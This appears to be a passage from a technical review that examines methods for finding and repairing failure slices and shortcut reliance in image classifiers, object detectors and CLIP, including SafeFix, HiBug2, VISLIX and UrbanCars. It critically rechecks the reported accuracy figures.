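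The control topics cover cases where a repair seems most likely to do damage. The model often labeled lemons beside tea as "consomme", a clear soup. A repair could fix this by teaching the model to answer "lemon" for any bowl or cup of brown liquid, so consomme itself became a control topic. Similarly, microwaves in kitchens are the control for the bananas on countertops, and witches with cauldrons are the control for the witches on brooms, whose hats had led the model to answer "cauldron".

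Other control topics keep the scene but remove the object, such as black tea without lemon, a fireplace without a broom, an empty wine rack, and pancakes with condensed milk but no lemon. These are good tests for a new shortcut, because a model that had learned to associate the scene with the label would predict the missing object.

Accuracy on the nineteen control topics went from 91.3% to 91.9% with targeted images, though a second table in the paper's appendix gives 91.2% for what should be the same result. Neither figure shows a meaningful drop in the average. Generic images lowered it slightly, to 90.8%. If the targeted model had improved on failures only by giving six labels more readily, it should have done worse on the control topics than the generic model, but it did not.

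However, Gao and colleagues chose the control topics by guessing where damage would appear, so the tests cannot reveal confusions the researchers did not foresee. Coverage is also uneven. Bananas and lemons have several control topics each, but candles have only torches and sandals only clogs. One training topic was a door wreath made of flip-flops, but they did not test the obvious counterpart, an ordinary wreath.

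The average can also hide a large loss on one topic. A ten-point drop on one of the nineteen control topics would lower the average by only about half a point, and small gains on other topics could offset it. Gao and colleagues do not report results for individual topics.

Gao and colleagues did not search the repaired model for new failures, although the original search took only twenty minutes per class. The twelve other failure topics do not replace a second search, because they were also failures of the original model.

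### Does this kind of fine-tuning do harm?

Xu and colleagues argue for editing training images partly because, they say, AdaVision's fine-tuning can make a model worse on images it used to handle well. They give no measurement of this and did not test AdaVision. The published results for this repair do not support the claim. Accuracy on ImageNet and the control topics stayed level, and accuracy across all classes of the shifted test sets rose slightly.

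The concern is reasonable for other models. Gao and colleagues caution that they repaired only one very large classifier, for a limited set of labels and in one round. Smaller models may forget more when they train on new data, as the nine-class classifier in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* did when fine-tuning continued until it classified every repair image correctly. For these models, Gao and colleagues suggest mixing in original training data or averaging the weights of the old and new models, but they tried neither in this experiment.

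### Detectors need boxes

AdaVision's testers also found failures in object detectors, which draw a box around each object and name it. For example, Google's commercial detector missed stop signs and bicycles partly covered by snow. These failures are harder to turn into training data than a classifier's. Every photograph in "lemon tea with lemon" can be labeled "lemon", so the tester only needs to mark each answer as pass or fail. A detector also has to learn where the stop sign is, which a fail mark does not show. Someone must draw the boxes, or the training method must be able to learn from knowing only that an answer was wrong. Captioning models have the same problem, because marking a caption as wrong does not provide a correct one.

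Yan, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *VISLIX*, avoid drawing boxes by retrieving images from the detector's training set, where the boxes already exist. They trained a detector to find people in photographs from PASCAL, an older collection with labeled boxes. Their system represents each missed person and each false detection as a vector, using the box and its surroundings, and clusters these vectors. Experts in driver-assistance systems inspected the clusters and saved eight slices, including people with bicycles, on boats and inside vehicles. One expert noticed a cluster of people with horses that the algorithm had not identified and marked it by hand.

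Yan and colleagues searched the training set for the images closest to a slice's average vector, and separately used CLIP to find training images that matched the slice's written description. For each slice, they selected three times as many training images as the slice contained. They then repeated the selected images until the set was as large as the original training set, and trained for one more pass.

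As a control, they trained another copy for one more pass on the original data. The main measure is mean average precision (mAP), which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real people the detector finds. The slice figures below are plain averages over the eight slices.

| Person detector | mAP | Precision, all images | Recall, all images | Precision, eight slices | Recall, eight slices |
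|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before | 0.754 | 0.609 | 0.799 | 0.483 | 0.719 |
| One more pass, original data | 0.727 | 0.607 | 0.778 | 0.515 | 0.713 |
| One more pass, images closest to the slices | 0.788 | 0.630 | 0.833 | 0.539 | 0.780 |
| One more pass, images matching the descriptions | 0.785 | 0.655 | 0.827 | 0.567 | 0.776 |

Both targeted sets raised mAP by about three points, while further training on the original data lowered it by almost three. Extra training alone therefore cannot explain the gain, and targeting added an estimated six points compared with that training. Precision and recall on all images also rose, so the detector did not simply draw more boxes.

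But the test does not show that the repair holds on new images. The experts picked the slices from the validation set after looking at the detector's failures there, and Yan and colleagues measured the improvement on the same set. The detector never trained on those photographs, but the search chose training images that resembled them. Some of the slice gains may also be luck, since even the control's average precision on the slices rose by three points. Testing on a third set of photographs, which neither the experts nor the search had used, would have addressed both problems.

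This repair only repeated images already in the training set, so if that set has no snow-covered stop signs, the detector will not learn to recognize them. The detector repair in *GH-ESD* has the same limit, because a team at Apple gave more weight to existing training images.

The Apple team repaired one slice, bicycles partly hidden by a person, in a standard detector trained on COCO. This is a collection of everyday photographs with labeled boxes. A VLM looked at each bicycle in the training images and scored how well it matched the description. The team then divided the objects into groups according to their class and whether the image probably contained a partly hidden bicycle. During fine-tuning, each group $u$ had a weight $q_u$, which grew with the group's loss $L_u$:

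$$q_u \leftarrow q_u\, e^{\eta L_u}, \qquad \eta = 10^{-5},$$

after which the weights were rescaled to sum to 1. The detector should thus pay more attention to the groups on which it does badly.

Before the repair, the detector's mAP on bicycles was 27.2 out of 100. Fine-tuning on all 3,252 training images with bicycles raised it to 28.6, and the weighted version raised it to 33.6. At first sight, targeting added five points to the 1.4 gained from ordinary fine-tuning.

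Two details of the training complicate this. The weighted version used a learning rate five times as high as the ordinary one, so it may have learned more in the same number of passes. The group weights also hardly changed during training. Ten passes in batches of 16 amount to about 2,000 updates, and with so small an $\eta$, a group whose loss was 1 higher than another's at every update would end up with only 2% more weight. Nearly all the reweighting must therefore have come from the starting weights, which were equal for every group however few objects it held. Equal weights would help any small group, whether or not it was part of a discovered failure.

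The team reports scores only for bicycles as a whole, not separately for bicycles partly hidden by a person, so the gain could come partly or mostly from other bicycles. It also reports no scores for COCO's other classes, although weighting groups equally changes how much each class counts in training and could easily have lowered some of those scores.

To compare discovery methods on classifiers, the team measured each repaired classifier's accuracy on the group where it does worst. On Waterbirds, where birds appear against misleading land or water backgrounds, four discovery methods led to scores between 88.9% and 90.4%, a spread smaller than the variation between runs. For recognizing blond hair in celebrity portraits, the scores ranged from 60.0% to 88.2%, so the choice of discovery method mattered a great deal there. The comparison doesn't include scores from before the repairs, so it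 cannot show how much any of them improved accuracy.

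## Editing training images to fill rare slices: SafeFix

SafeFix, a method by Xu and colleagues, starts from training images, as the detector repairs did, but edits them to add what the training set lacks. If the training set has few red-haired people, for example, SafeFix turns other people's hair red and trains the classifier on both the edited and original images.

### What a prompt leaves open

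Generating the missing images from a prompt seems simpler than editing existing ones. Chen, Li and Xu (2023) tested this with HiBug, a predecessor of HiBug2. Like HiBug2, it tags every image with attributes. It then turns each of the 200 tag combinations with the highest error rates in each class into a prompt, for example for a photo of several black dogs with a person in the snow.

The test used ten ImageNet classes, with images generated from only the class name as the generic-data control. The original classifier had an error rate of 12.7% on 2,000 test images. Adding 10,000 class-name images lowered it to 8.8%, and adding the same number of images from the failure prompts instead lowered it to 8.0%. Class-name images alone therefore achieved 3.9 points of the 4.7-point reduction, and describing the failures reduced the error by a further 0.8 points, or 16 test images.

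The original classifier got 35.5% of the failure-prompt images wrong, compared with 16.6% of the class-name images. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the prompts produce hard cases. But some of the images may be mislabeled, because the generator doesn't always draw what the prompt asks for, and a correct answer on a mislabeled image counts as an error. Chen and colleagues left out their other two tasks, recognizing lipstick and identifying retail products, because they found that Stable Diffusion had trouble drawing the right class.

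A prompt also leaves most of the image unspecified, so a generated red-haired woman differs from the women in the training photographs in pose, lighting, framing and many other ways. A classifier can learn from any of these differences. Editing a training photograph keeps more of the original. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a person labeled "not wearing lipstick" is edited from black hair and a happy expression to red hair and a sad expression, and the label stays the same. Training on both versions should teach the classifier that hair color and expression do not affect the label.

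There is also a statistical reason to expect this. If SafeFix edits a random sample of photographs, lipstick is as common among the edited redheads as in the whole training set. This weakens any link between red hair and lipstick in the original data, so the classifier is less likely to use hair color as a shortcut. It could also lower accuracy if the link holds in the test photographs, because hair color is then a useful cue.

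### Editing and filtering the images

SafeFix finds failures much as HiBug does. GPT-4 proposes attributes, and BLIP, a question-answering model, assigns each image a value for each attribute. SafeFix then flags rare values on which the classifier is inaccurate and chooses a few with the highest error rates. Xu and colleagues tested it on two tasks. In the first, recognizing lipstick in celebrity portraits from CelebA, they targeted red hair, brown skin and sad expressions. In the second, classifying images from ten classes of everyday objects such as backpacks and barber chairs, which they call ImageNet10, they targeted pink objects and fabric textures. For a classifier based on CLIP, SafeFix selected yellow hair instead of red hair, and orange objects instead of pink ones.

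To edit a photograph, SafeFix extracts its soft outlines and passes them to ControlNet, an addition to Stable Diffusion that makes the new image follow a given layout. The prompt names the new attributes and includes an instruction not to change other colors. However, the outlines contain no color, and Xu and colleagues do not describe any other way that the generator receives the original photograph. This matters for the lipstick task because lipstick mostly changes color, and the outlines preserve the shape of the mouth but leave the generator to produce the lip color again.

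Keeping the label correct therefore depends on the filter. A VLM, usually Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answers yes/no questions about each new image, such as whether the person has red hair and is wearing lipstick, each asked separately. SafeFix keeps the image only if every intended attribute is present and the lipstick answer matches the original label. About 70% of the edited faces and just over 80% of the edited objects pass. The failed edits that Xu and colleagues show include one that gave the background a reddish tint without changing the hair and one that produced a pink barber chair that still looked like leather.

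These pass rates measure only how often the VLM accepted an image, although Xu and colleagues sometimes call them the filter's accuracy. Nobody compared the VLM's answers with human judgments. Qwen accepted about 80% of the sad expressions, while another VLM, LLaVA, accepted over 95%, so either at least one of them was often wrong or the expressions were too ambiguous to judge.

Two other papers give reason for caution about such filters. *ImgEdit* (2025) compared VLM ratings of edited images with human ratings. A version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained specifically to rate edits came within one point of the human score almost 70% of the time, and the ordinary version, which SafeFix uses, did substantially worse. *EditInspector* (2025) also found that leading VLMs are poor at assessing edits. Both papers tested broader judgments than whether someone's hair is red, so SafeFix's filter may do better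 on its simpler questions.

The filter's answers about lipstick are harder to trust. It classified over 98% of the edits as keeping their original label, which is surprising if the generator had no information about lip color. The generator may give most women colored lips, which would make the labels usually right. But the filter may also be using gender to predict lipstick, the shortcut that HiBug found in a lipstick classifier. A few hundred human labels could distinguish between these explanations.

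### Gains in overall accuracy

Xu and colleagues retrained each classifier on its original training set plus the accepted edits. They added 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 edited images to 80,000 CelebA photographs, and 100, 500 or 1,000 to 10,400 ImageNet10 photographs. The table gives percent accuracy on the validation images, averaged over the three amounts. DA-CDM and Mask-ControlNet also generate new versions of real images but do not target failures. Mask-ControlNet, for example, produces partly covered faces.

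| Task and classifier | Before | Class-name prompts | HiBug failure prompts | DA-CDM | Mask-ControlNet | SafeFix with Qwen |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Lipstick, ResNet-18 | 90.68 | 90.82 | 90.85 | 90.66 | 90.91 | 91.59 |
| Lipstick, ViT | 85.07 | 85.83 | 86.73 | 85.83 | 87.58 | 87.27 |
| Lipstick, CLIP | 89.85 | 89.86 | 89.99 | 89.96 | 90.03 | 90.66 |
| ImageNet10, ResNet-18 | 71.81 | 72.03 | 73.04 | 73.49 | 72.56 | 73.62 |
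| ImageNet10, ViT | 97.46 | 97.02 | 97.50 | 97.45 | 97.35 | 97.98 |
| ImageNet10, CLIP | 93.73 | 93.87 | 93.72 | 93.85 | 93.59 | 94.50 |

SafeFix raised accuracy in all six cases, with most individual gains between 0.5 and 2.6 points. On average, it also beat HiBug's failure prompts in every case. For the lipstick task, though, the comparison uses HiBug in a setting that the HiBug paper had avoided because the generator handled it badly.

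On CelebA, Mask-ControlNet was more accurate than SafeFix for the ViT with 10,000 added images (87.88% versus 87.08%), although Xu and colleagues write that SafeFix had the highest accuracy for every model and amount of added data. On ImageNet10, DA-CDM came close to SafeFix for the ResNet. Methods that do not look for failures can therefore sometimes produce similar overall gains.

Xu and colleagues computed these scores on the same validation images they used to choose which attributes to edit, and they had no separate test set. They also don't report how much the scores vary between training runs. On the 2,600 ImageNet10 validation images, the ViT's gain of half a point is about 14 images.

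They also tested editing and filtering separately, on the ResNet for the lipstick task. Averaged over the three amounts, accuracy was 90.85% with neither, 91.08% with filtering alone, 91.40% with editing alone and 91.59% with both. Most of the advantage over HiBug's prompts therefore comes from editing. The filter's effect was less consistent, and with 5,000 prompt-only images it lowered accuracy from 90.87% to 90.73%. Leaving in the roughly 30% of edits that the filter would reject lowered accuracy by only about 0.2 points, so bad edits seem to have done little harm here.

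Measurements of the images fit the argument for editing. On ImageNet10, a standard comparison of image features found SafeFix's images closer to real photographs than HiBug's, with a distance of 0.149 versus 0.241. SafeFix's images were also less varied and matched their descriptions slightly less well.

### The repaired slices, counted in images

A repair should improve accuracy most on the slice it targets. After Xu and colleagues added 100 edited images to the ImageNet10 training set, the ResNet's accuracy on pink objects rose from 69.90% to 74.76%, and on fabric textures from 65.85% to 75.61%. Accuracy on objects photographed against rocks, which they had not targeted, did not change.

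SafeFix does not give the sizes of the pink and fabric slices, but the percentages nearly determine them. A rare slice can contain at most 5% of the 2,600 validation images, or 130. Within this limit, the pink percentages fit only a slice of 103 images, with 72 correct answers before the repair and 77 after it. The fabric percentages fit a slice of 41 images, with 27 correct answers before and 31 after, but they also fit 82 or 123 images, with the correct answers doubled or tripled to match. The number of correct answers therefore rose by five for pink and by four, eight or twelve for fabric.

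Retraining alone could produce a change like the one on pink objects. Yan, Xiong and colleagues compared two copies of an ImageNet classifier, which disagreed on about half as many images as either copy got wrong. At that rate, two ResNets trained on the same ImageNet10 data would disagree on about 15 of the 103 pink images. If each disagreement were equally likely to favor either ResNet, one would classify at least five more images correctly than the other about 30% of the time.

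The ResNet also improved on many images that the repair did not target. Its overall accuracy rose from 71.81% to 74.08%, a net gain of 59 images. At most 17 of these were pink or made of fabric, so at least 42 were neither. Xu and colleagues' conclusion that the gains are concentrated on the targeted failures therefore holds only for percentages, not for numbers of images. What the ResNet learned about pink and fabric from 100 images added to 10,400 seems unlikely to explain the gain on so many unrelated images. Part of the gain may come from an unlucky first training run, especially since every other augmentation method also beat the original ResNet.

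Xu and colleagues do give the slice size for red hair, which is 621 people in the CelebA validation set. The repair added 10,000 edited images, raising red-haired people's share of the training set from 3% to about 14%. The ResNet classified 559 of the 621 correctly before the repair and 567 after it (though the printed percentage corresponds to 568). Accuracy rose 1.3 points for red-haired people and about one point for all validation images. At the overall rate, the ResNet would have classified about six more red-haired people correctly, so the targeted training added only two or three beyond that.

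It is also unclear whether red hair was a failure to begin with. Getting 559 of 621 right is an accuracy of 90.0%, which is 0.7 points below the overall 90.7% and within the one-point margin. Elsewhere Xu and colleagues give the slice's accuracy as 89.01%, which would count as a failure, but no number of right answers out of 621 gives that percentage. It is possible with the 2,484 red-haired people in the training set, so Xu and colleagues may have compared training accuracy on the slice with overall validation accuracy.

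Overall accuracy can reveal little about a targeted slice. When the 10,000 edited images targeted only sad expressions, the ResNet reached 91.76% overall accuracy, the highest of any combination of attributes at that size, but only 90.66% on sad faces.

### Repairing something that had not failed

The CLIP classifier did badly on yellow hair but not on red hair, although both were rare, so red hair was a useful control. Xu and colleagues trained one copy of the classifier with yellow-hair edits and another with red-hair edits. The yellow-hair edits raised accuracy on yellow-haired people by 5.14 points, while the red-hair edits lowered accuracy on red-haired people by 0.81 points.

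They take the drop as a warning that adding images without a diagnosis can do harm. But if the slice contains the same 621 red-haired people, a drop of 0.81 points is five images, which is again within the variation expected from retraining. The red-hair edits showed no benefit on their own slice, but the drop is only weak evidence that they did harm.

The yellow-hair gain is the best evidence that SafeFix can repair a diagnosed failure. Xu and colleagues do not give the size of this slice, but it could contain up to 1,000 people. At that size, the 5.14-point gain would be about 51 images, which would be hard to explain by chance. The same gain in a much smaller slice would be weaker evidence.

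The red-hair copy also improved on sad expressions and on the whole validation set, and Xu and colleagues call these gains comparable to those from the yellow-hair edits. Overall accuracy can therefore rise even when the edits target something the classifier already handled well, so the overall gains are poor evidence that the diagnosis was right.

### Searching the repaired model again

Xu and colleagues repeated the search for failures after the repair, which neither Jain and colleagues nor Gao and colleagues did. For the ResNet on the lipstick task, the number of flagged slices fell from 10 to 4 when the edits combined red hair, brown skin and sad expressions, and to 7 when they changed only the expression. On ImageNet10, it fell from 13 to 7 with pink fabric edits, to 9 with pink edits and to 10 with fabric edits.

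The SafeFix paper concludes that its method repairs models without introducing new bugs. The counts of flagged slices cannot show this because they do not identify the slices. A fall from 10 to 4 could mean that six old failures disappeared and no new ones appeared, or that nine disappeared and three new ones appeared. A list of the flagged slices before and after the repair would show whether any were new.

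A slice can also end up on the list by chance. If the ResNet's true accuracy on a slice of 103 images equals its average of about 72%, its measured accuracy will still fall more than one point below average about 41% of the time. Retraining can move such slices on or off the list without any real repair.

This random movement should not lower the total on its own, since new slices would tend to replace the old ones, so the lower counts are some evidence that rare slices improved relative to the rest. Judging the strength of that evidence would require the count for a ResNet retrained without edits, preferably several times. The counts also depend on the thresholds for rarity and low accuracy, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge.

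Reusing the same images also tends to make slices selected for low accuracy look worse than they are. Chen and colleagues checked HiBug's flagged slices on new images without repairing the model. Lipstick slices that had scored at least 20 points below average on the validation set were only 10 points below average on the new images, and ImageNet classes showed a similar result. Retail product slices stayed 24 points below average, so those failures were mostly real. Measuring a repair therefore requires new images for both the "before" and "after" scores. Otherwise, part of the apparent improvement may be the slice returning to its usual accuracy.

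Xu and colleagues propose, as future work, repeating diagnosis, editing and retraining until the search flags no more slices. Each new search would have the same blind spots as the first because it uses the same fixed set of attributes, which they list as a limitation. Konforti and colleagues also leave connecting their discovery method to repair for future work. If a repeated cycle keeps using one validation set, it may stop because the model now does well on those particular images. Much of the editing and retraining would also go to slices that look bad by chance. Using new validation images in each round would reduce both problems.

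HiBug2 partly addresses the limits of a validation set by predicting failures that the set does not contain. Chen and colleagues do this either by replacing one tag of a known failure with a similar tag or by asking GPT for tag combinations that are likely to cause errors. In image classification, models were 7.6% less accurate on slices predicted by replacing tags, and 18.4% less accurate on those suggested by GPT, than they were overall. Researchers could use the same procedure to look for new failures after a repair, although Chen and colleagues report it only for unrepaired models.

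### Real images for the same kind of slice

HiBug2 repairs models with real images instead of edited ones. It tags a pool of new images and selects those that belong to the slices with the lowest accuracy. Chen and colleagues compared this method with random selection and with applying the same selection rule to HiBug's slices. They measured accuracy for classifying bears, and average precision for locating people's joints and for detecting cars and pedestrians. All scores come from separate test sets and are averaged over five runs.

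| Task | New images | Before | Random images | HiBug slices | HiBug2 slices |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Classifying five kinds of bears | 500 | 0.780 | 0.817 | 0.832 | 0.839 |
| Locating joints | 1,241 | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.831 | 0.839 |
| Detecting cars and pedestrians | 500 | 0.651 | 0.655 | 0.673 | 0.683 |

For bears, random images account for 3.7 of the 5.9 points that HiBug2 gained. The test set has only 250 images, so HiBug2's lead over random selection is between five and six images, and its lead over HiBug is fewer than two. Averaging over five runs reduces the variation from training but not the uncertainty from the small test set. In the detection task, targeting added 2.8 of the 3.2 points, and random images hardly helped.

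HiBug had earlier shown a similar dependence on the task. Adding 500 selected real images lowered the error rate on retail products from 22.2% to 6.0%, while adding random images lowered it to 9.6%. For a lipstick classifier that started from pretrained weights, 8,000 selected images lowered the error rate from 9.0% to 7.1%, compared with 8.2% for random ones. Within each slice, HiBug also prioritized images with uncertain predictions, so its advantage over random selection does not come only from finding the right slices.

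SafeFix and HiBug2 were never tested on the same task, so these results cannot show whether real images work better than edited ones. Xu and colleagues left HiBug2 out of their comparison because it retrieves images instead of generating them. They suggest combining the two approaches by using SafeFix's VLM filter to check images from the web.

HiBug2's repair scores cover whole test sets, not the targeted slices alone. In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues repaired a single slice, white teddy bears sitting down, by fine-tuning the bear classifier on 20 such images and none of the original training data. Accuracy on the slice rose from 50.0% to 87.5%. HiBug2 ignores slices with fewer than ten images, so these percentages fit a slice of 16 images, with 8 and then 14 classified correctly, or a larger slice.

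Accuracy on failure slices that shared the color or the pose rose from 84.0% to 86.2%, while accuracy on those that shared neither fell from 82.9% to 79.1%. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting on the 20 images. All 20 showed teddy bears, so the classifier may also have become more likely to label other bears as teddy bears.

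## Repairs that made another error more common: shortcuts and hard negatives

The teddy-bear repair lowered accuracy on some other bears, but ordinary photographs differ in too many ways to show why. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) built a dataset with two known shortcuts so that they could remove one and measure the effect on the other.

### Two planted shortcuts

Each image in the UrbanCars dataset is a car and a second object pasted onto a background photograph. The classifier has to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The background may also be urban (an alley) or country (a forest road), and so may the object (a fire hydrant or a cow). The background matches the type of car in 95% of training images, and so does the object. The two cues are independent, so both match in 90.25% of images, only the object matches in 4.75%, only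 the background matches in another 4.75%, and neither matches in 0.25%.

Li and colleagues compute accuracy on test images weighted to match the training set's mix. Each gap in the table is the difference, in percentage points, between this accuracy and accuracy on images with the misleading cue.

| Training | Accuracy, training mix | Gap, background misleads | Gap, object misleads | Gap, both mislead |
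|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard | 97.6 | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Balanced by background | 92.6 | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Balanced by object | 93.1 | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Balanced by both | 71.1 | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |
| JTT, errors after one pass | 95.9 | −8.1 | −13.3 | −40.1 |
| JTT, errors after two passes | 94.6 | −23.3 | −5.3 | −52.1 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7 | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

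Balancing means discarding images from the larger groups until all groups are the same size. Balancing by background removed the background gap but more than tripled the object gap. Balancing by object had the opposite effect, increasing the background gap from 15 to 60 points. Balancing by both cues nearly closed all the gaps, but it left only about 1% of the training images, and accuracy on the training mix fell to 71.1%.

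JTT, short for "just train twice", is closer to the repairs in earlier sections because it uses a model's own errors. It trains a classifier briefly, finds the training images it gets wrong, and gives them more weight when training a new one. The effect depended on when JTT collected the errors. After one pass through the data, a standard classifier's answers matched the background on 82.6% of validation images and the object on 60.6%, so its errors came mostly from misleading backgrounds. Using those errors narrowed the background gap but widened the object gap. After two passes, the classifier relied on the two cues about equally, and using the errors from that point narrowed the object gap and widened the background gap.

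Methods that did not target a shortcut could also have this effect. CutMix, which pastes part of one training photograph onto another, narrowed the object gap to 4.8 points but widened the background gap to 45.

### How removing one cue exposes another

Balancing the data by background stops the background from predicting the type of car, but the object still predicts it 95% of the time. The classifier then makes larger training errors on images it used to get right from the background. Training reduces these errors by increasing the weight on other useful cues, and the object is probably easier to learn than the car's shape.

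However, the object gap can widen even if the classifier relies on the object no more than before. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, shows this for a simplified classifier that adds up the evidence from independent cues. A cue that matches the label with probability $\rho$ contributes

$$s = \log\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$$

when it points to the right answer and $-s$ when it misleads. The classifier is right when the total is positive. For a cue that matches 95% of the time, $s$ is 2.94. Suppose the car's shape is a reliable guide 90% of the time, which gives it a weight of 2.20. For images in which the shape points to the right answer, the totals are:

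| Misleading cue | Total before the repair | Total after removing the background cue |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 8.09 | 5.14 |
| Background | 2.20 | 5.14 |
| Object | 2.20 | −0.75 |
| Both | −3.69 | −0.75 |

The repair leaves the object's weight at 2.94. Before the repair, a matching background canceled the effect of a misleading object, so the car's shape determined the prediction. Without the background cue, the object outweighs the shape. Alavi calls this a loss of accidental support. In this model, removing a cue can lower accuracy on some groups of images, but never on the worst group.

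The UrbanCars results fit part of this account. Once the background has no influence, accuracy should be the same whether only the object misleads or both cues do. After balancing by background, the gaps in these two cases were 36.4 and 35.8 points. After balancing by object, the gaps were 60.2 points when only the background misleads and 62.4 points when both cues do. Accuracy when both cues mislead rose after either kind of balancing, but balancing by object raised it only from 28.4% to 30.7%. That small gain suggests the classifier also relied more on the background, or learned the shape of cars less well from a tenth of the images.

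Alavi tested the theory on bird photographs with two shortcuts, the background and a watermark. Training on images with swapped backgrounds lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% when only the watermark was misleading. Training instead on images with watermarks added and removed lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% when only the background was misleading. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with background swaps, to 85.8% with watermark edits, and to 98.2% with both, so in this case treating the second shortcut removed the new error.

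The losses can be much larger with more shortcuts. Alavi removed four of eight planted cues in an experiment on cats and dogs. When only some of the other four were misleading, accuracy fell by an average of 42.4 points. Accuracy dropped significantly for 11 of the 15 possible combinations of misleading cues and improved for none.

Whether such a repair is worthwhile depends on how often each combination of cues occurs. In the UrbanCars training mix, images with only a misleading object are 19 times as common as those with both a misleading object and a misleading background. Balancing by background roughly doubled accuracy on the rarest images, but the error rate for the whole mix rose from 2.4% to 7.4%.

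### The watermark on cardboard boxes

Li and colleagues also found a shortcut in ImageNet that nobody had planted. Many training images in the "carton" class carry a Chinese watermark with the name or contact details of a carton factory, but the test images of cartons do not. When they placed a similar watermark on every test image, a standard ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. CLIP models that had never trained on ImageNet also gained 12 to 16 points on cartons, probably because web collections contain similar watermarked pictures.

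They then retrained only the last layer of a ResNet-50 on images with altered watermarks, textures or backgrounds. After training on altered watermarks, adding a watermark lowered overall accuracy by 5.8 points instead of 25.4, but a separate measure of reliance on the background rose slightly, from 5.19 to 5.34 points. Training on altered backgrounds lowered the background measure to 4.67 points but increased the watermark's effect on carton accuracy from 30 to 36 points.

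Li and colleagues count these increases as further cases in which reliance on one shortcut grows as reliance on another shrinks. The evidence is much weaker than in UrbanCars. ImageNet has only 50 test images per class, so the six-point increase for cartons amounts to three images. Across all classes, background training slightly reduced the harm from the watermark.

### Removing several shortcuts at once

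The proposed remedy, Last Layer Ensemble, trains several last layers on the same features. One layer learns from unaltered images, and each of the others learns from a single kind of alteration, such as swapped backgrounds. An additional layer estimates which alteration a new image most resembles and combines their predictions accordingly. On UrbanCars, this kept every gap below six points with little loss of accuracy on the training mix. On ImageNet, it reduced the measures of reliance on watermarks, textures and backgrounds together. A single last layer trained on all the alterations reduced most of these measures less, perhaps because some alterations interfere with others. For example, changing an image's texture can make a watermark stand out more.

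The method works only for shortcuts that someone has already identified and knows how to alter. *MiMu* (2025), a later method for handling several shortcuts, leaves unknown ones to future work. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that the usual tests check only for known shortcuts, so a model could pass them while relying on an unknown one.

Alavi tries to find the shortcuts automatically. A VLM captions images that the classifier gets wrong or has difficulty with, and images it classifies correctly and confidently. A language model uses the differences between the two sets of captions to suggest possible shortcuts, and the system edits images to test whether each shortcut affects the classifier's output. This method identified both shortcuts in UrbanCars. In one run on the bird photographs, it found the watermark only in the second round,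 after training had removed the effect of the background. A single search before a repair can therefore miss the shortcut that matters most afterwards.

Making suitable edits was harder than finding the shortcuts. On UrbanCars, standard training reached 20.0% accuracy on the worst group. Accuracy rose to 94.1% when the benchmark's own tools swapped backgrounds and objects, but only to 72.0% with generated edits. On three datasets with known backgrounds, only 14% to 43% of the generated edits that passed the automatic check had changed the type of background.

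An edit that accidentally changes the object does more harm. Alavi swapped the backgrounds of the bird photographs, but in 5% of the edits also replaced the bird with one of the other class and kept the old label. Accuracy on the worst group fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. In the mistaken edits, the bird contradicted the label while the watermark usually still matched it, so the classifier learned to rely more on the watermark. It tolerated more such mistakes when the edits covered the watermark too. Xu and colleagues found a small loss of overall accuracy when they left unfiltered edits in the SafeFix training data, but this result does not rule out the same kind of damage.

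### Teaching CLIP to notice small changes

A repair can also create a shortcut in the text. CLIP often fails to distinguish "a brown dog holding a white frisbee" from "a white dog holding a brown frisbee". A common repair is to train it on hard negatives, which are incorrect captions that differ only slightly from the correct one.

NegCLIP, an early example, makes its hard negatives by shuffling words in the original captions. *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval* (2026) gives its loss for matching images to captions as

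$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\log\frac{\kappa(v_i,t_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{B}\kappa(v_i,t_j)+\sum_{j=1}^{B}\kappa(v_i,\tilde t_j)}.$$

Here $B$ is the number of images in a batch, $v_i$ is the vector of image $i$, $t_i$ is the vector of its caption, and $\tilde t_i$ is the vector of the shuffled caption. The function $\kappa$ increases with the similarity between an image and a caption. The shuffled captions appear only in the denominator, so lowering their scores always reduces the loss.

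Using a shuffled caption as a negative causes a problem when the caption is still correct, as when "a cat and a dog" becomes "a dog and a cat". *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2025) notes that NegCLIP's method can produce such captions. Even if every shuffled caption were wrong, a model could reduce its training error by learning to reject any caption that looks altered.

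Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* using hard positives, which are small rewordings that keep a caption's meaning. They paired each of about 56,000 images with its original caption, a hard negative and a hard positive. In one half of the test, they made the hard positive by replacing a word, such as "holding" with "grasping" or "white" with "ivory". In the other half, they swapped two phrases, so "the crouched cat and the open door" became "the open door and the crouched cat". The hard negative for that image was "the open cat and the crouched door".

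The table shows how often each correct caption scored higher than the hard negative. Kamath and colleagues give the figures for the original caption and for both correct captions together. The figures for the reworded caption alone can be calculated from their other results.

| Model | Replacement: original | Replacement: reworded | Replacement: both | Swap: original | Swap: reworded | Swap: both |
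|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CLIP | 61.6 | 55.2 | 46.8 | 60.5 | 60.4 | 49.6 |
| NegCLIP | 68.6 | 57.1 | 52.1 | 70.9 | 68.9 | 56.7 |
| SVLC | 76.6 | 52.3 | 44.5 | 72.4 | 71.6 | 61.6 |
| DAC-LLM | 87.6 | 50.3 | 48.9 | 72.0 | 71.8 | 61.1 |
| Kamath, hard negatives only | 73.9 | 58.5 | 55.7 | 74.3 | 71.8 | 60.5 |
| Kamath, hard negatives and positives | 69.0 | 63.9 | 58.0 | 73.2 | 71.9 | 61.1 |

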